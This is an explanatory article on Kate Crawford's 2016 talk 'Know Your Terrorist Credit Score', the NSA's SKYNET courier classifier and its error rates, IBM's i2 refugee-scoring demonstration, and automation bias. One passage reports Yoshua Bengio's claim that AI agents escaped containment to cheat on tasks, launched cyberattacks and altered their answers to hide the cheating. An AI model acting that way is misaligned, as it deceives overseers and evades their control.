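# Kate Crawford's 2016 talk "Know Your Terrorist Credit Score"

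## What did Crawford argue in the talk?

The Australian scholar Kate Crawford gave "Know Your Terrorist Credit Score", a talk on machine learning and surveillance, in Berlin on 2 May 2016. She argued that fear of a future superintelligent machine hides the harm that existing systems do when companies and states use them to sort people, and that this harm falls first on the least privileged. She proposed a framework of data ethics and law as a remedy.

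Crawford was then a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, a visiting professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute. She studied the social effects of big data, according to *Public panel discussion who rules the internet*, Leibniz-HBI's notice for a panel she sat on in those years.

Crawford spoke at re:publica, a yearly Berlin conference on the internet and society, on the opening day of its tenth edition. DW's *10th Annual Re:publica Conference Opens* (2016) puts the number of speakers at nearly 850, and re:publica's *From the Kalkscheune* reports that the organisers expected more than 7,000 visitors. Crawford had an hour on the main stage, from 17:15. The programme entry, re:publica's *Know your terrorist credit score!* (2016), labels the talk "Beginner" and lists two questions: how machine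 learning and predictive analytics change people's lives, and why twentieth-century models of privacy struggle to keep up.

Most of the systems at issue are classifiers. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, called training data, to sort new cases into classes. If it is trained on several thousand old loans, each marked "repaid" or "not repaid", it learns which features went with default. Nobody writes the rule by hand, and a bias in the examples passes into the rule. The output is often a score that ranks people by how closely they resemble one of the classes, and someone has to choose the cut-off at which the score has consequences. A threat score ranks people, or their phones, by how closely their data resembles that of known suspects. Much of that data can be metadata, which includes the time and place of a communication and the phone numbers involved, but not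 its content.

### The recording

The German National Library of Science and Technology (TIB) holds the recording, which runs for about 54 minutes and has the DOI 10.5446/20549. The catalogue entry, TIB's *Know your terrorist credit score!*, includes time-stamped subject tags that software generated. They make a rough index, and now and then a comic one. At 24:45 the list has "Automatic differentiation", a technique for computing derivatives that mathematicians shorten to AD, next to "Google", "Search engine" and "Gender". Crawford was presumably talking about ads. Read with that sort of allowance, the tags suggest this order:

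| From | Likely subject | Tags that point to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2:11 | The singularity | "Mathematical singularity" |
| 9:42 | A system that profiles people | "Twitter", "Profil (magazine)", "Client" |
| 12:41 | Punched cards and image recognition | "Punched card", "Pattern recognition" |
| 24:45 | Advertising and gender | "Automatic differentiation", "Gender" |
| 26:43 | A chatbot | "Chatterbot" |
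| 30:42 | Metadata, then leaked slides | "Metadata", "Slide rule" |
| 33:17 | Privacy law | "Physical law", "Information privacy" |
| 34:29 | Black boxes | "Black box", "Algorithm" |
| 40:11 | Codes of ethics | "Code", "Self-organization" |
| 42:05 | Unequal power | "Power (physics)", "Asymmetry" |

The last six or seven minutes probably went to questions from the audience.

An index like this does not show what Crawford said about these subjects. The closest source is re:publica's *Don't Be Afraid of AI* (2016), the conference's own interview piece about the talk. For most of the middle part, her views come from two companion texts from November 2016. *Data Streams*, by Steyerl and Crawford, is a conversation between Crawford and the artist Hito Steyerl, recorded on 7 November. *Why Equality and Social Impact Must Be Part of the A.I. Future* (Shepard, 2016) is a magazine profile of Crawford.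 Both date from six months after the Berlin talk, and Crawford may have changed her examples or her views in between.

### The argument about the singularity

The singularity is a supposed future point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve beyond human control. Judging by the tags, Crawford discussed it for about five minutes near the start, and the tag "Inequality" appears at 6:11, just before she moved on. That fits the argument in the interview.

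Crawford began with the public's fear of artificial intelligence, telling re:publica in an interview that debate dwelt on a machine so clever that it overthrows the human race. She thought this worry dated from the 1950s, and named the philosopher Nick Bostrom (who appears in the interview as "Nick Boston") as its current representative. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that leave no room for them.

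She next argued that the technology worth worrying about had already arrived. Cameras, wearable devices and learning programs were recognising faces and voices and predicting what people would do. She thought the debate was stuck in an all-or-nothing attitude and left out the systems that people relied on every day. "Singularity hides the problem", she said. Her argument depends on this claim that worrying about the singularity draws attention away from the dangers of existing technology. That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo also argued, in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), that fears about AI's future impacts were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems.

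Crawford then turned to who gets hurt. "For now, technology is used on the least privileged", she told the conference's interviewer, giving the example of an IBM experiment meant to distinguish refugees from jihadists.

In the companion texts, Crawford also describes the people who fear domination by a superintelligent AI. She told Shepard that they tend to be very wealthy, and generally white and male. To Steyerl she called them today's "apex predators", people at the top of the food chain who have never had a machine above them, while everyone else already lives with systems that subjugate them. It is unclear whether she used this image in Berlin. On 26 June 2016, eight weeks after the talk, she made her case to a general readership in an essay for *The New York Times*, which she lists among her publications as "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem".

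Some of these premises are better supported than others. Nobody disputes that such systems were in use in 2016. The interview gives only one example to support the general claim that they harm the least privileged most. Better evidence appeared three weeks after the talk, when the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that Florida courts used to predict reoffending. According to Shepard's summary, Black defendants were twice as likely to be wrongly predicted to reoffend violently. The interview gives no evidence for the distraction claim, which would need support such as a count of research money or of the hours legislators spend on each subject. The remark about apex predators may explain why the fear became popular among investors, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is justified.

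### From punched cards to black boxes

The profiling system at 9:42 is most likely IBM's. In November Crawford told Steyerl that she saw IBM's project as a small case of a much wider habit of scoring people, and by then she had a new example. The British car insurer Admiral had tried to market an app that, by her account, would raise or lower premiums based on what drivers wrote on Facebook. Exclamation marks and words such as "always" and "never" counted as signs of a rash driver. Facebook blocked the plan, but it clearly illustrates her objection to using a correlation to set one person's price without explaining why the correlation should hold.

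The longest block of tags starts at 12:41 and covers seven minutes on punched cards, photographs and image recognition. The November conversation is again the best guide to this part. Crawford had been looking through old advertising for the Hollerith machines, the punched-card tabulators that IBM's German subsidiary supplied in the 1930s. One picture showed a giant eye floating over a town and shining beams into the houses, whose windows were the holes of a punched card. Steyerl pointed out that the machines had helped the Nazi state organise deportations. Crawford compared them with Faception, a new product whose makers promised to predict intelligence and criminality from the shape of a face. She complained that phrenology and physiognomy, which science had rejected long ago, were coming back in trained classifiers, where the old assumption is harder to see.

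The tags give only the subjects of the advertising and chatbot segments that follow. SKYNET, a program in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) scored phone users in Pakistan, most likely came up with the metadata and the slides after 30:42. Crawford had seen such slides herself during months in the archive of NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked. She told Steyerl she was struck by how fallible the agency looked. The slides read like the boasts of a young man who could track anybody and was anxious for approval. She also saw analysts struggling with too much data, because once the possible correlations become infinite, it is hard to keep any of them tied to the real world. Her account does not fit the picture of an all-seeing state, and it makes her criticism of threat scores partly a criticism of the analysts' competence.

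Crawford spent about seven minutes on privacy law and black boxes, then turned to remedies. A black box here is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose workings are hidden. A company or agency may keep the method secret, the method may be too complex for anyone to follow, or both. Crawford's examples in Shepard cover each cause. Neither the defendants in Florida nor their prosecutors understood how the risk program worked. With deep neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of learned numerical weights, even the builders could not yet explain how they produced a given result.

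### The remedy

Crawford told re:publica that she wanted a legal framework to make artificial intelligence more transparent, democratic and fair, along with systems that would help people be less judgemental. She proposed starting with a search for faults, because people who know where machines discriminate are much better placed to design fair ones. The interview presents this optimistic programme as a way to take away fear. She also wanted big data to be used against existing inequality.

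It is hard to tell how much further she went on stage. The tags after 40:11 suggest that she discussed professional organisations and their codes of ethics, returned briefly to the singularity and robots, and then turned to law, power and a checklist. That would fit an argument that codes of conduct are too weak when one side holds all the data, but this is an inference from the tags. The published interview gives little detail about the framework. It mentions no law or regulator and does not say what a person with a bad score could demand, although Crawford had worked on that question in a 2014 law review article with Jason Schultz.

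Later in the year, Crawford added detail on one part of her argument. She and Calo called for ways to measure how AI systems affect the people they are used on, and she told Shepard that there was a "huge gap" between the money going into AI and the effort to test its effects. She also appealed to the industry's self-interest, arguing that a prominent system that works badly would damage the field much more than a delay to make it fairer.

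Crawford seems to have become less sure of two other parts of the programme as 2016 went on: transparency and accuracy. Her abstract for a talk of the same title in Barcelona on 17 June, in UOC-Telefónica Chair's *Know Your Terrorist Credit Score*, is nearly identical to the Berlin one except for its claim that twentieth-century models of "privacy and transparency" now struggle to keep up. Her article with Mike Ananny on the limits of the transparency ideal came out the same year. On accuracy, a person whom a system misrecognises may lose a flat, a loan or a release from jail, and so has reason to want better recognition. But Crawford told Steyerl that the better the system knows people, the more thoroughly it captures them. Steyerl preferred the errors. Crawford called the problem a paradox with no straightforward political solution, whereas in May she had been confident that knowing the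 faults would lead to fair machines.

### The reply, ten years on

The usual answer to Crawford's opening argument is that the two concerns are compatible. A legislature can require both audits of risk scores and tests for loss of control. The distraction claim holds only if the total amount of attention is fixed. Even then, it bears only on how people should divide their effort and does not show that the more distant danger is unreal.

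By 2026 that danger was also less distant. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is among the best-known researchers who fear loss of control. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he wrote that recent cybersecurity incidents had given the world a "real-world preview" of it. On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Crawford had contrasted the harms of existing systems with the "killer robots of the future". The agents Bengio described are existing systems too, so her rule of looking first at what machines already do now covers some of the dangers she had left to futurists.

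Her account of who worries about runaway AI also fits Bengio badly. He runs LawZero, a non-profit with CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and he wants institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. Such measures could cover biased scores as well as runaway agents.

The distraction argument still has defenders. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting the future as a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption draws public attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. This version is harder to answer with Bengio's evidence, because executives may gain from talk of doom even if the danger is real.

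Crawford, now a research professor at the University of Southern California, gave her more recent views at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, reports that she still rejects the comparison with human intelligence and describes agents as "statistical probability at scale". But she now worries about agents, both on the battlefield and as openings for attack. Her greatest fear is that nobody will be held accountable for what they do, because designer, deployer, client and user can each blame the next. She expects regulators to insist on a chain of accountability, with systems that trace where a decision was made. This position is more definite than anything in the Berlin interview. She also warned that agents able to read every draft, deleted picture and recorded conversation upend privacy "as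 we have known it".

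## How did SKYNET score people, and how often would it be wrong?

The slides that Crawford most likely discussed in Berlin, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describe an attempt to find al-Qaeda's couriers through their phones. The top-secret presentation, subtitled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning" and dated 5 June 2012, came from Snowden's archive. The Intercept (2015), a news site that reported on the archive, published it on 8 May 2015 with a second set of slides on the wider program. Couriers were an obvious target because the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by using calling patterns to track one.

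The analysts started with a handful of selectors they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. "Selector" is the NSA's word for an identifier it can search for, such as a phone number or SIM card. A selector may not match a single person, since one man may carry three SIM cards and a family may share a phone. The analysts asked whether metadata could reveal other selectors that "behave similarly" among the roughly 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They did not trace calls outward from the known couriers, so someone with no link to any suspect could still score highly.

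### From call records to a score

The call records came in bulk from Pakistan's major telecom providers, according to the companion slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). Analysts used them to find out, for example, who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom those people called on arrival. They also looked for signs of caution, such as swapping SIM cards, switching the phone off often or only receiving calls. The slides list "courier machine learning models" as one of the tools.

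The June presentation is about those models. For each selector, the analysts computed 80 numbers, called features, that describe its social contacts, daily routine and travel. One feature counts the different network cells a phone connected to, and the couriers' phones used more of them than typical Pakistani phones did. Another is the average number of incoming voice calls per day.

The analysts first scored each phone by its similarity to the average courier's. They treated 80 features as coordinates, making each phone a point in 80-dimensional space, and gave higher scores to phones closer to the couriers' average point, or centroid. This method worked badly. To catch half of the couriers, the analysts had to accept false alarms on 20% of other phones, or 43% when they used only outgoing communications. Picking phones at random would have produced false alarms on 50%.

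They then tried a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone used more than thirty cells that week or made fewer than two calls a day, and then labels the phone "courier" or "not courier". A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples. A forest therefore uses many trees, each built from a different random sample of the examples and features, and the share of trees that label a phone "courier" can serve as its score. Unlike the centroid method, a forest can detect combinations of features, such as frequent travel by someone who rarely makes calls.

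### Seven couriers and 100,000 strangers

The test used seven pairs of identifiers, each a phone number and the identity number of a SIM card. For each pair in turn, the analysts trained the classifier on the other six pairs and on ordinary Pakistani selectors, then checked how highly the held-out pair scored. For comparison, they drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

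A classifier's miss rate is the share of real targets it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. A stricter cut-off lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The analysts reported that the random forest had a false alarm rate of 0.18% at the cut-off that missed half of the couriers. To get more training data, they then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

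| Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Selectors already under surveillance in the top 500 | The same in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Centroid, outgoing only | 43% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

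These rates are based on very few cases. The 0.008% is eight selectors out of 100,000. The cut-off depends on the rank of the middle courier of seven, and even if the seven were a fair sample of all couriers, the true miss rate at that cut-off could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The seven may not all have been different people, either. If two of the pairs belonged to one man who had changed his SIM card, holding out one pair would have left his habits in the training data.

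The error rate also depended on whom the couriers were compared with. The centroid method had error rates of 10–20% in early experiments, but it did much worse when the analysts compared couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and left out selectors belonging to the United States and its closest intelligence partners.

Adding the numbers from reports to the training data also worsened the mean reciprocal rank, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure averages one divided by the rank of each held-out courier, so a perfect classifier scores 1. The analysts' closing slide lists the improved false alarm rate with a reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which comes from the version before they added those numbers.

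### The 21 selectors

The analysts next ran the forest over all 55 million selectors. Of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had them under surveillance. That is about 33 times as many as random choice would produce, and the analysts concluded they were "on the right track".

The scores clearly carried some information about whom the agency was interested in, but the agency watches people for many reasons. The analysts expected 0.64 tasked selectors in 500, or about one in 780. If that rate held across the 55 million, about 70,000 selectors were under surveillance, far more than any plausible number of al-Qaeda couriers. The part of the list of top hits that The Intercept could read included people with alleged ties to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's own spy agency and one selector described only as "Sikh Extremist".

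Some of the 21 may also have been training examples. The agency already knew the numbers from the courier reports, and the analysts did not say whether they removed them before counting. If they left them in, part of the rise from 5 to 21 came from the classifier finding phones it had been trained on. The other 479 selectors in the top 500 were not under surveillance. The analysts said that many untasked selectors had interesting travel patterns, but did not report checking who was using them.

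### What the error rates imply for 55 million phones

A false alarm rate of 0.008% sounds tiny, but the number of wrong flags also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population searched. What matters to a person with a high score is precision, the share of flagged cases that are real targets. For *N* selectors of which *T* are real targets, with miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*:

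precision = *T*(1 − *m*) / [*T*(1 − *m*) + (*N* − *T*)*f*]

The top line is the number of real targets flagged, and the bottom line adds the number of harmless selectors flagged. With 55 million selectors, a false alarm rate of 0.18% produces about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% produces about 4,400. The slides do not give the number of couriers in Pakistan, so the left-hand column below is an assumption.

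| Courier selectors (assumed) | Found at a 50% miss rate | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |

For a flag to be right even half of the time at the lower rate, couriers would have had to use about 8,800 selectors.

In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had imagined a more extreme case, a system that wrongly flags 1% of harmless events and misses one plot in a thousand. If it searched a trillion events for ten plots, it would raise a billion false alarms for every plot it found. Computer security has the same problem, and according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false alarms create work because an analyst has to examine each one.

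After 2001 the NSA mined American phone records under a program named Stellar Wind, with results that fit this arithmetic. The phone numbers that looked central to a terrorist network often belonged to takeaway restaurants. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, estimated that 99% of the tips came to nothing, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*. Stellar Wind mapped who called whom, which SKYNET's courier models did not do, so Mueller's figure cannot be used to estimate SKYNET's precision.

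A classifier with low precision can still be useful. With 1,000 courier selectors, a phone flagged at the lower rate would be more than 5,000 times as likely to be a courier's as one picked at random. Analysts could also ignore the cut-off and look only at the 500 highest-scoring phones, where precision may have been higher. An inquiry could reasonably start from such a list, provided that someone checks each name before anyone acts against that person.

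### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide identifies "the highest scoring selector that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore" as probably belonging to Ahmad Zaidan, a Syrian who was then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. That selector scored highest among those that had visited both cities, but not necessarily among all 55 million. The slide has his photograph and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

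The classifier found only that a phone, probably Zaidan's, moved and made calls like a courier's. That may well have been correct, since he had interviewed bin Laden several times, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son and received tapes from al-Qaeda for broadcast. The Committee to Protect Journalists thought the NSA's evidence reflected a reporter's ordinary contact with sources (CPJ, 2015). Phone metadata could not establish whether he had joined an organisation.

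The label of al-Qaeda member almost certainly came from somewhere else. The copy of the slide in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) shows a person number from TIDE, the US government's database of more than a million people with suspected links to terrorism. The reporters inferred that the government already had a file on Zaidan. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015) likewise says that SKYNET "reidentified" a man who was already a target. The slide does not show when or why the government added him to the database, and the NSA declined to explain.

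Zaidan denied belonging to either group and, as CorpWatch reports, pointed out that the two are sworn enemies. He told The Intercept, in *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), that he had published every interview and that anyone with an objection could have come to ask him in Islamabad. Papers from bin Laden's compound support his denial, since they show bin Laden treating him as a press office would treat a journalist. In August 2010, bin Laden discussed a documentary Zaidan was planning and told his deputies to suggest a broadcast date but not to interfere in its production.

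If Zaidan was telling the truth, the classifier and the watchlist were both wrong about him. The analysts presented him among their findings, with the al-Qaeda label beside his name. An existing error in the watchlist would therefore have made the classifier look accurate, and the same could be true of any of the 21 tasked selectors. Zaidan moved his work to the United Arab Emirates after the leak and later sued the US government.

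### Did SKYNET kill innocent people?

In February 2016, less than three months before Crawford's talk, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued on the technology site Ars Technica that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. The campaign group Privacy International summarised their argument in *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, noting that American drones had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004 and that the US government had classed most of them as extremists. The Ars Technica article also gave the figure of 99,000 mislabelled Pakistanis, which Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* repeats. That figure comes from applying the 0.18% rate to 55 million selectors. It assumes that the agency used the weaker version of the classifier and flagged everyone above the cut-off, but the slides don't confirm either assumption.

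Ars Technica's expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He called the NSA's assessment "ridiculously optimistic" if the analysts had tested the classifier on the same records they used to train it. The analysts did not do this for the couriers. They held each pair out of the training data, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes this test correctly. Ball's objection may still apply to the strangers, because the slides don't make clear whether the 100,000 selectors in the test were also in the training data. A random forest fits its training examples closely, so reusing them would make the false alarm rate look far too low.

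Ball was also right that there were too few known couriers to train and test the model on. He told SC Magazine, more mildly, that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

CorpWatch also pointed out that if some of the 100,000 strangers were terrorists, the NSA was training its classifier to ignore people like them. The effect was probably small for couriers. With 1,000 courier selectors among 55 million, a random draw of 100,000 would contain about two. Two would hardly matter among the 180 false alarms behind the 0.18% rate, but they would matter if there were only eight false alarms.

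Martin Robbins replied to Ars Technica in *The Guardian* within days. *Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz 2016) summarises his argument: the method was a normal way to sift a large dataset, it produced leads for tracking an organisation and probably not targets, and the slides presented an experiment not yet in use. The law professor Ashley Deeks took a similar view in *Predicting Enemies* (2018), describing the program as a search for people close to al-Qaeda who might have useful intelligence.

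"Experiment" is a fair description of the courier classifier. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that the tasked selectors near the top were "hopefully indicative" of good performance in the wild. The word fits the rest of SKYNET less well. The companion slides list suspicious selectors that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore in November 2011. They also describe a routine in which analysts who had found a common meeting place would look up the phones present there, check them for shared contacts, and repeat the procedure with the new selectors. A "human in the loop" reviewed the travel reports. Under this routine, a false alarm would probably lead to more surveillance of both the person flagged and anyone nearby.

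Nothing published shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. The dates also count against "thousands" of deaths, since the drone deaths go back to 2004 and the analysts were still testing the courier classifier in June 2012. But people had reason to fear that scores could lead to strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and the United States carried out "signature" strikes based on suspicious patterns of behaviour. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* describes a probable case in which a drone killed a man a few days after he preached against al-Qaeda.

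The best-documented killing of this kind involved no classifier. In September 2010, an American air strike in northern Afghanistan killed Zabet Amanullah, who was travelling in a parliamentary candidate's election convoy. CorpWatch reports that a detainee had told interrogators that a phone number belonged to a Taliban leader, Muhammad Amin. Analysts mapped the calls connected to it, but nobody checked who either man was. The phone was Amanullah's, and Amin was alive in Pakistan. A more accurate scoring program would not have saved Amanullah, which supports Gerwitz's complaint that blaming bad algorithms for such deaths makes them look like a technical fault when a bureaucracy is responsible for the decisions.

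The slides and the arithmetic therefore support a narrower charge than the one in Ars Technica. The NSA tested its classifier on too few couriers to know how well it worked, and for any plausible number of couriers, most of the phones it flagged would have belonged to people who weren't couriers. Whether that contributed to anyone's death depends on what officials did with the list. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says officials were unlikely to have let a program like SKYNET pick targets by itself, and that metadata analysis was more likely one of several sources behind a human decision. Only the US government's records could show how much weight it carried.

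## Was there a terrorist credit score?

SKYNET secretly scored real phones, while IBM publicly demonstrated its system on invented refugees. The talk's title most likely goes back to Defense One's *Refugee or Terrorist?*, a news report from late January 2016, about three months before Crawford spoke. Andrew Borene, a strategy executive at IBM, told the reporter that the company's software could score asylum seekers. "It's like a credit score," he said. Neither he nor the reporter used the phrase "terrorist credit score", which seems to be Crawford's own.

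### What IBM demonstrated

The software, i2 Enterprise Insight Analysis, combines records from many sources, including free text such as news reports, and looks for links between them. *IBM's Terrorist-Hunting Software Raises Troubling Questions* (Levinson-Waldman, 2016) notes that IBM launched it in late 2014 as a tool against cybercrime. During the refugee crisis of 2015, IBM's staff in Europe passed on a new worry that ISIS might have sent some of the men coming off the boats. These men were of fighting age and, in Borene's words, "looked awfully healthy" among the starved arrivals. IBM set out to show that i2 could pick out the few asylum seekers who had links to jihadism or were lying about who they were.

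IBM finished the demonstration in October 2015, shortly before the Paris attacks. It matched its fictional list of passport-carrying refugees against several other datasets. Perhaps the most important was a list of people killed in the war, which IBM compiled from press reports and other sources. Another dataset covered the black market for passports on the Dark Web, the part of the internet reachable only with anonymising software. IBM said it had anonymised or obscured the personal details. It invented a third dataset, modelled on the metadata that border guards already had.

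It is unclear how these sources produced a score. The casualty list could presumably expose a traveller using a dead man's name, and the passport data could show where forged papers came from. Borene described the score as the likelihood that asylum seekers were who they said they were, produced quickly enough for a border guard or a policeman on the beat to use.

The score therefore measured identity, which is a poor guide to how dangerous someone is. People fleeing their own government may be unable to get a genuine passport, and an attacker may travel under his own name. It is also unclear whether a high score was good or bad. Borene describes a high score as reassuring, like a high credit score, whereas Levinson-Waldman describes a "risk score" whose high values would flag someone for closer scrutiny.

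The demonstration also could not show how accurate the score was, because the list was fictional and its only impostors were those the designers had put there. A false alarm rate measured on such a list would be weak evidence of the rate among real refugees, and Defense One reports no error rates.

IBM staged a second scenario, in which someone set off a bomb at a train station by text message. An analyst searched invented phone records by drawing a circle round the station on a map and selecting the time of the explosion, and found the phone that had sent the text. The software then brought up connected numbers and addresses. Levinson-Waldman points out that this is a search for a bomber's associates after an attack, which is much easier than predicting an attack.

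### Crawford's versions

The conference's interview gives the best idea of how Crawford presented this in Berlin. According to re:publica, IBM had fed in a massive amount of data and cross-correlated it with "new arrivals", a phrase that suggests real people. Crawford asked how anyone could know that a particular person had generated the data.

By November she had further objections. She told Steyerl that the score was "being tested and deployed" on a very vulnerable population that did not know about it. She also mocked the evidence used for the score. In Steyerl and Crawford, the system checks whether someone has liked a particular DJ on Twitter and guesses that this person might be staking out the nightclub.

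The DJ appears in Defense One's report, but in a separate scenario from the refugees. The reporter asks readers to imagine an analyst who already suspects somebody. Municipal records show the suspect has had several parking tickets outside a concert venue, and a second person has had tickets there at other times. Both follow a DJ who will play the venue next month. This gives the analyst a possible accomplice, a place and a date. Crawford left out the parking tickets and the earlier suspicion, and applied the rest to the refugees.

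Crawford (2021) returned to the example five years later in *The Atlas of AI*, in the chapter "State", straight after a passage on signature strikes. She uses it to argue that the military habit of acting on a pattern in data has spread to civilian life, usually in the form of a score. She no longer mentions the DJ, and she now calls the score "experimental" and "hypothetical". But she still writes that Syrian refugees did not know IBM was harvesting their personal data for the trial, and she treats the case as one of many in which states use refugees to test new systems of control.

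| | Defense One | Crawford, 2016 | Crawford, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the score | Hypothetical | "Tested and deployed" | "Experimental", "hypothetical" |
| People scored | A fictional list | Real refugees, unaware of it | Unclear, but real refugees' data went in |
| List of the dead | War casualties | Not mentioned | People who drowned off Greece and Turkey |
| Twitter | Only in the DJ illustration | The main example of weak evidence | One of the sources IBM harvested |

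Crawford may have had another source for the drownings and for Twitter, but Defense One's account supports only a much narrower version of the claim about harvested data. The casualty list named real people, and the passport data may have included refugees who had bought papers. IBM is unlikely to have asked them or their families for permission. That is a fair objection to how the data was used, but it does not mean that anyone received a score.

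### Did any government use it on refugees?

There seems to be no public record of a government running the i2 score on real asylum seekers. Levinson-Waldman called it "hypothetical as of now" a week after the Defense One report, and Privacy International's *IBM claims its i2 software can identify terrorists* describes a test on a fictional list. The lack of a record doesn't prove that no government has tried it, since an intelligence or border agency would have little reason to announce such a trial.

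Two real projects came close in different ways. Australia's immigration department tested another IBM product, Watson Discovery Advisor, for 11 months, according to Computerworld's *Government takes stock of IBM Watson's future role*. The department planned to use it to analyse news feeds and government reports, not to score people, and decided against further trials. Germany's migration office went further, using different software to address IBM's question about real applicants. Biometric Update's *AI used in migrant agencies globally* describes pilots in which the office used face recognition, dialect recognition and analysis of mobile phones to check asylum seekers' identity and country of origin.

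IBM no longer owns i2, but the new owner still aims the product at border agencies. Its national security lead discussed using i2 for border security in an October 2025 BizTechReports interview, *Intelligence-Led Border Security in the Age of AI*.

The public evidence therefore does not support Crawford's charge of secret deployment. Her question about who generated the data is still valid, and it is a particular problem for a system meant to catch people using other people's names. Her broader point about the least privileged is also valid in a weaker form, because IBM chose asylum seekers as the suspects when it demonstrated its software. Her objection to weak correlations needs more testing, because Borene had an answer to it.

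### "A piece of data"

Borene answered that nobody should treat the score as a verdict. He called a credit score a "wonderful piece of data", but said that a lender making a big decision looks at other things too, and that someone with a mediocre score can be the safer borrower. He is right in principle, because a weak clue can be useful when combined with others that are independent of it.

The DJ example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that parking tickets outside the venue are ten times as common among people planning to attack it as among everyone else, and that following the DJ is too. A program that treats the two facts as independent multiplies the ratios, so it raises the odds of being an attacker a hundredfold for a person with both. But people who park outside a concert venue tend to like the acts that play there. If nearly all the ticketed drivers follow the DJ, the second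 fact adds almost nothing, and the odds rise only about tenfold. Crawford misattributed the example, but she was right that it is bad evidence. As with SKYNET, attackers are so rare that almost everyone flagged would be innocent anyway.

A score can also produce the evidence that later seems to confirm it. In the same chapter of her book, Crawford describes the work of the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent more than two years observing the Los Angeles police. Officers more closely watched people who had many points in the department's system, which made them more likely to stop those people, and each stop added points. An officer who then used the record of stops to check the score would be counting the same suspicion twice.

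Another weakness of the comparison with credit is that lenders eventually find out who repaid, so they can correct a bad scoring rule. Levinson-Waldman similarly argues that card fraud is common enough to leave a robust pattern, while terrorist attacks are too few to have a reliable "signature". Borrowers in many countries also have legal rights over their scores, unlike IBM's hypothetical refugees.

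Whether Borene's caveat holds depends mostly on who reads the score. An analyst at headquarters, with a dedicated terminal and a web of connections to explore, may well treat it as one clue among many, but a border guard has a few minutes and perhaps no other information about the traveller.

### How a score steers a decision

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

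In the first experiment, 135 people from a university reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. They were right 72.1% of the time at first, but only 53.8% of the time after a disagreement. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed their answer in 67.3% of such cases. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, much as Borene warned that a score is not an absolute indicator of guilt.

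These participants had reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of what they had seen, never learned whether the robot had been right, and in the second experiment rated it as better at the task than themselves. They were not officials, but a border guard checking a stranger's passport may be in much the same position. IBM's demonstration offered no evidence about whether its score deserved that trust.

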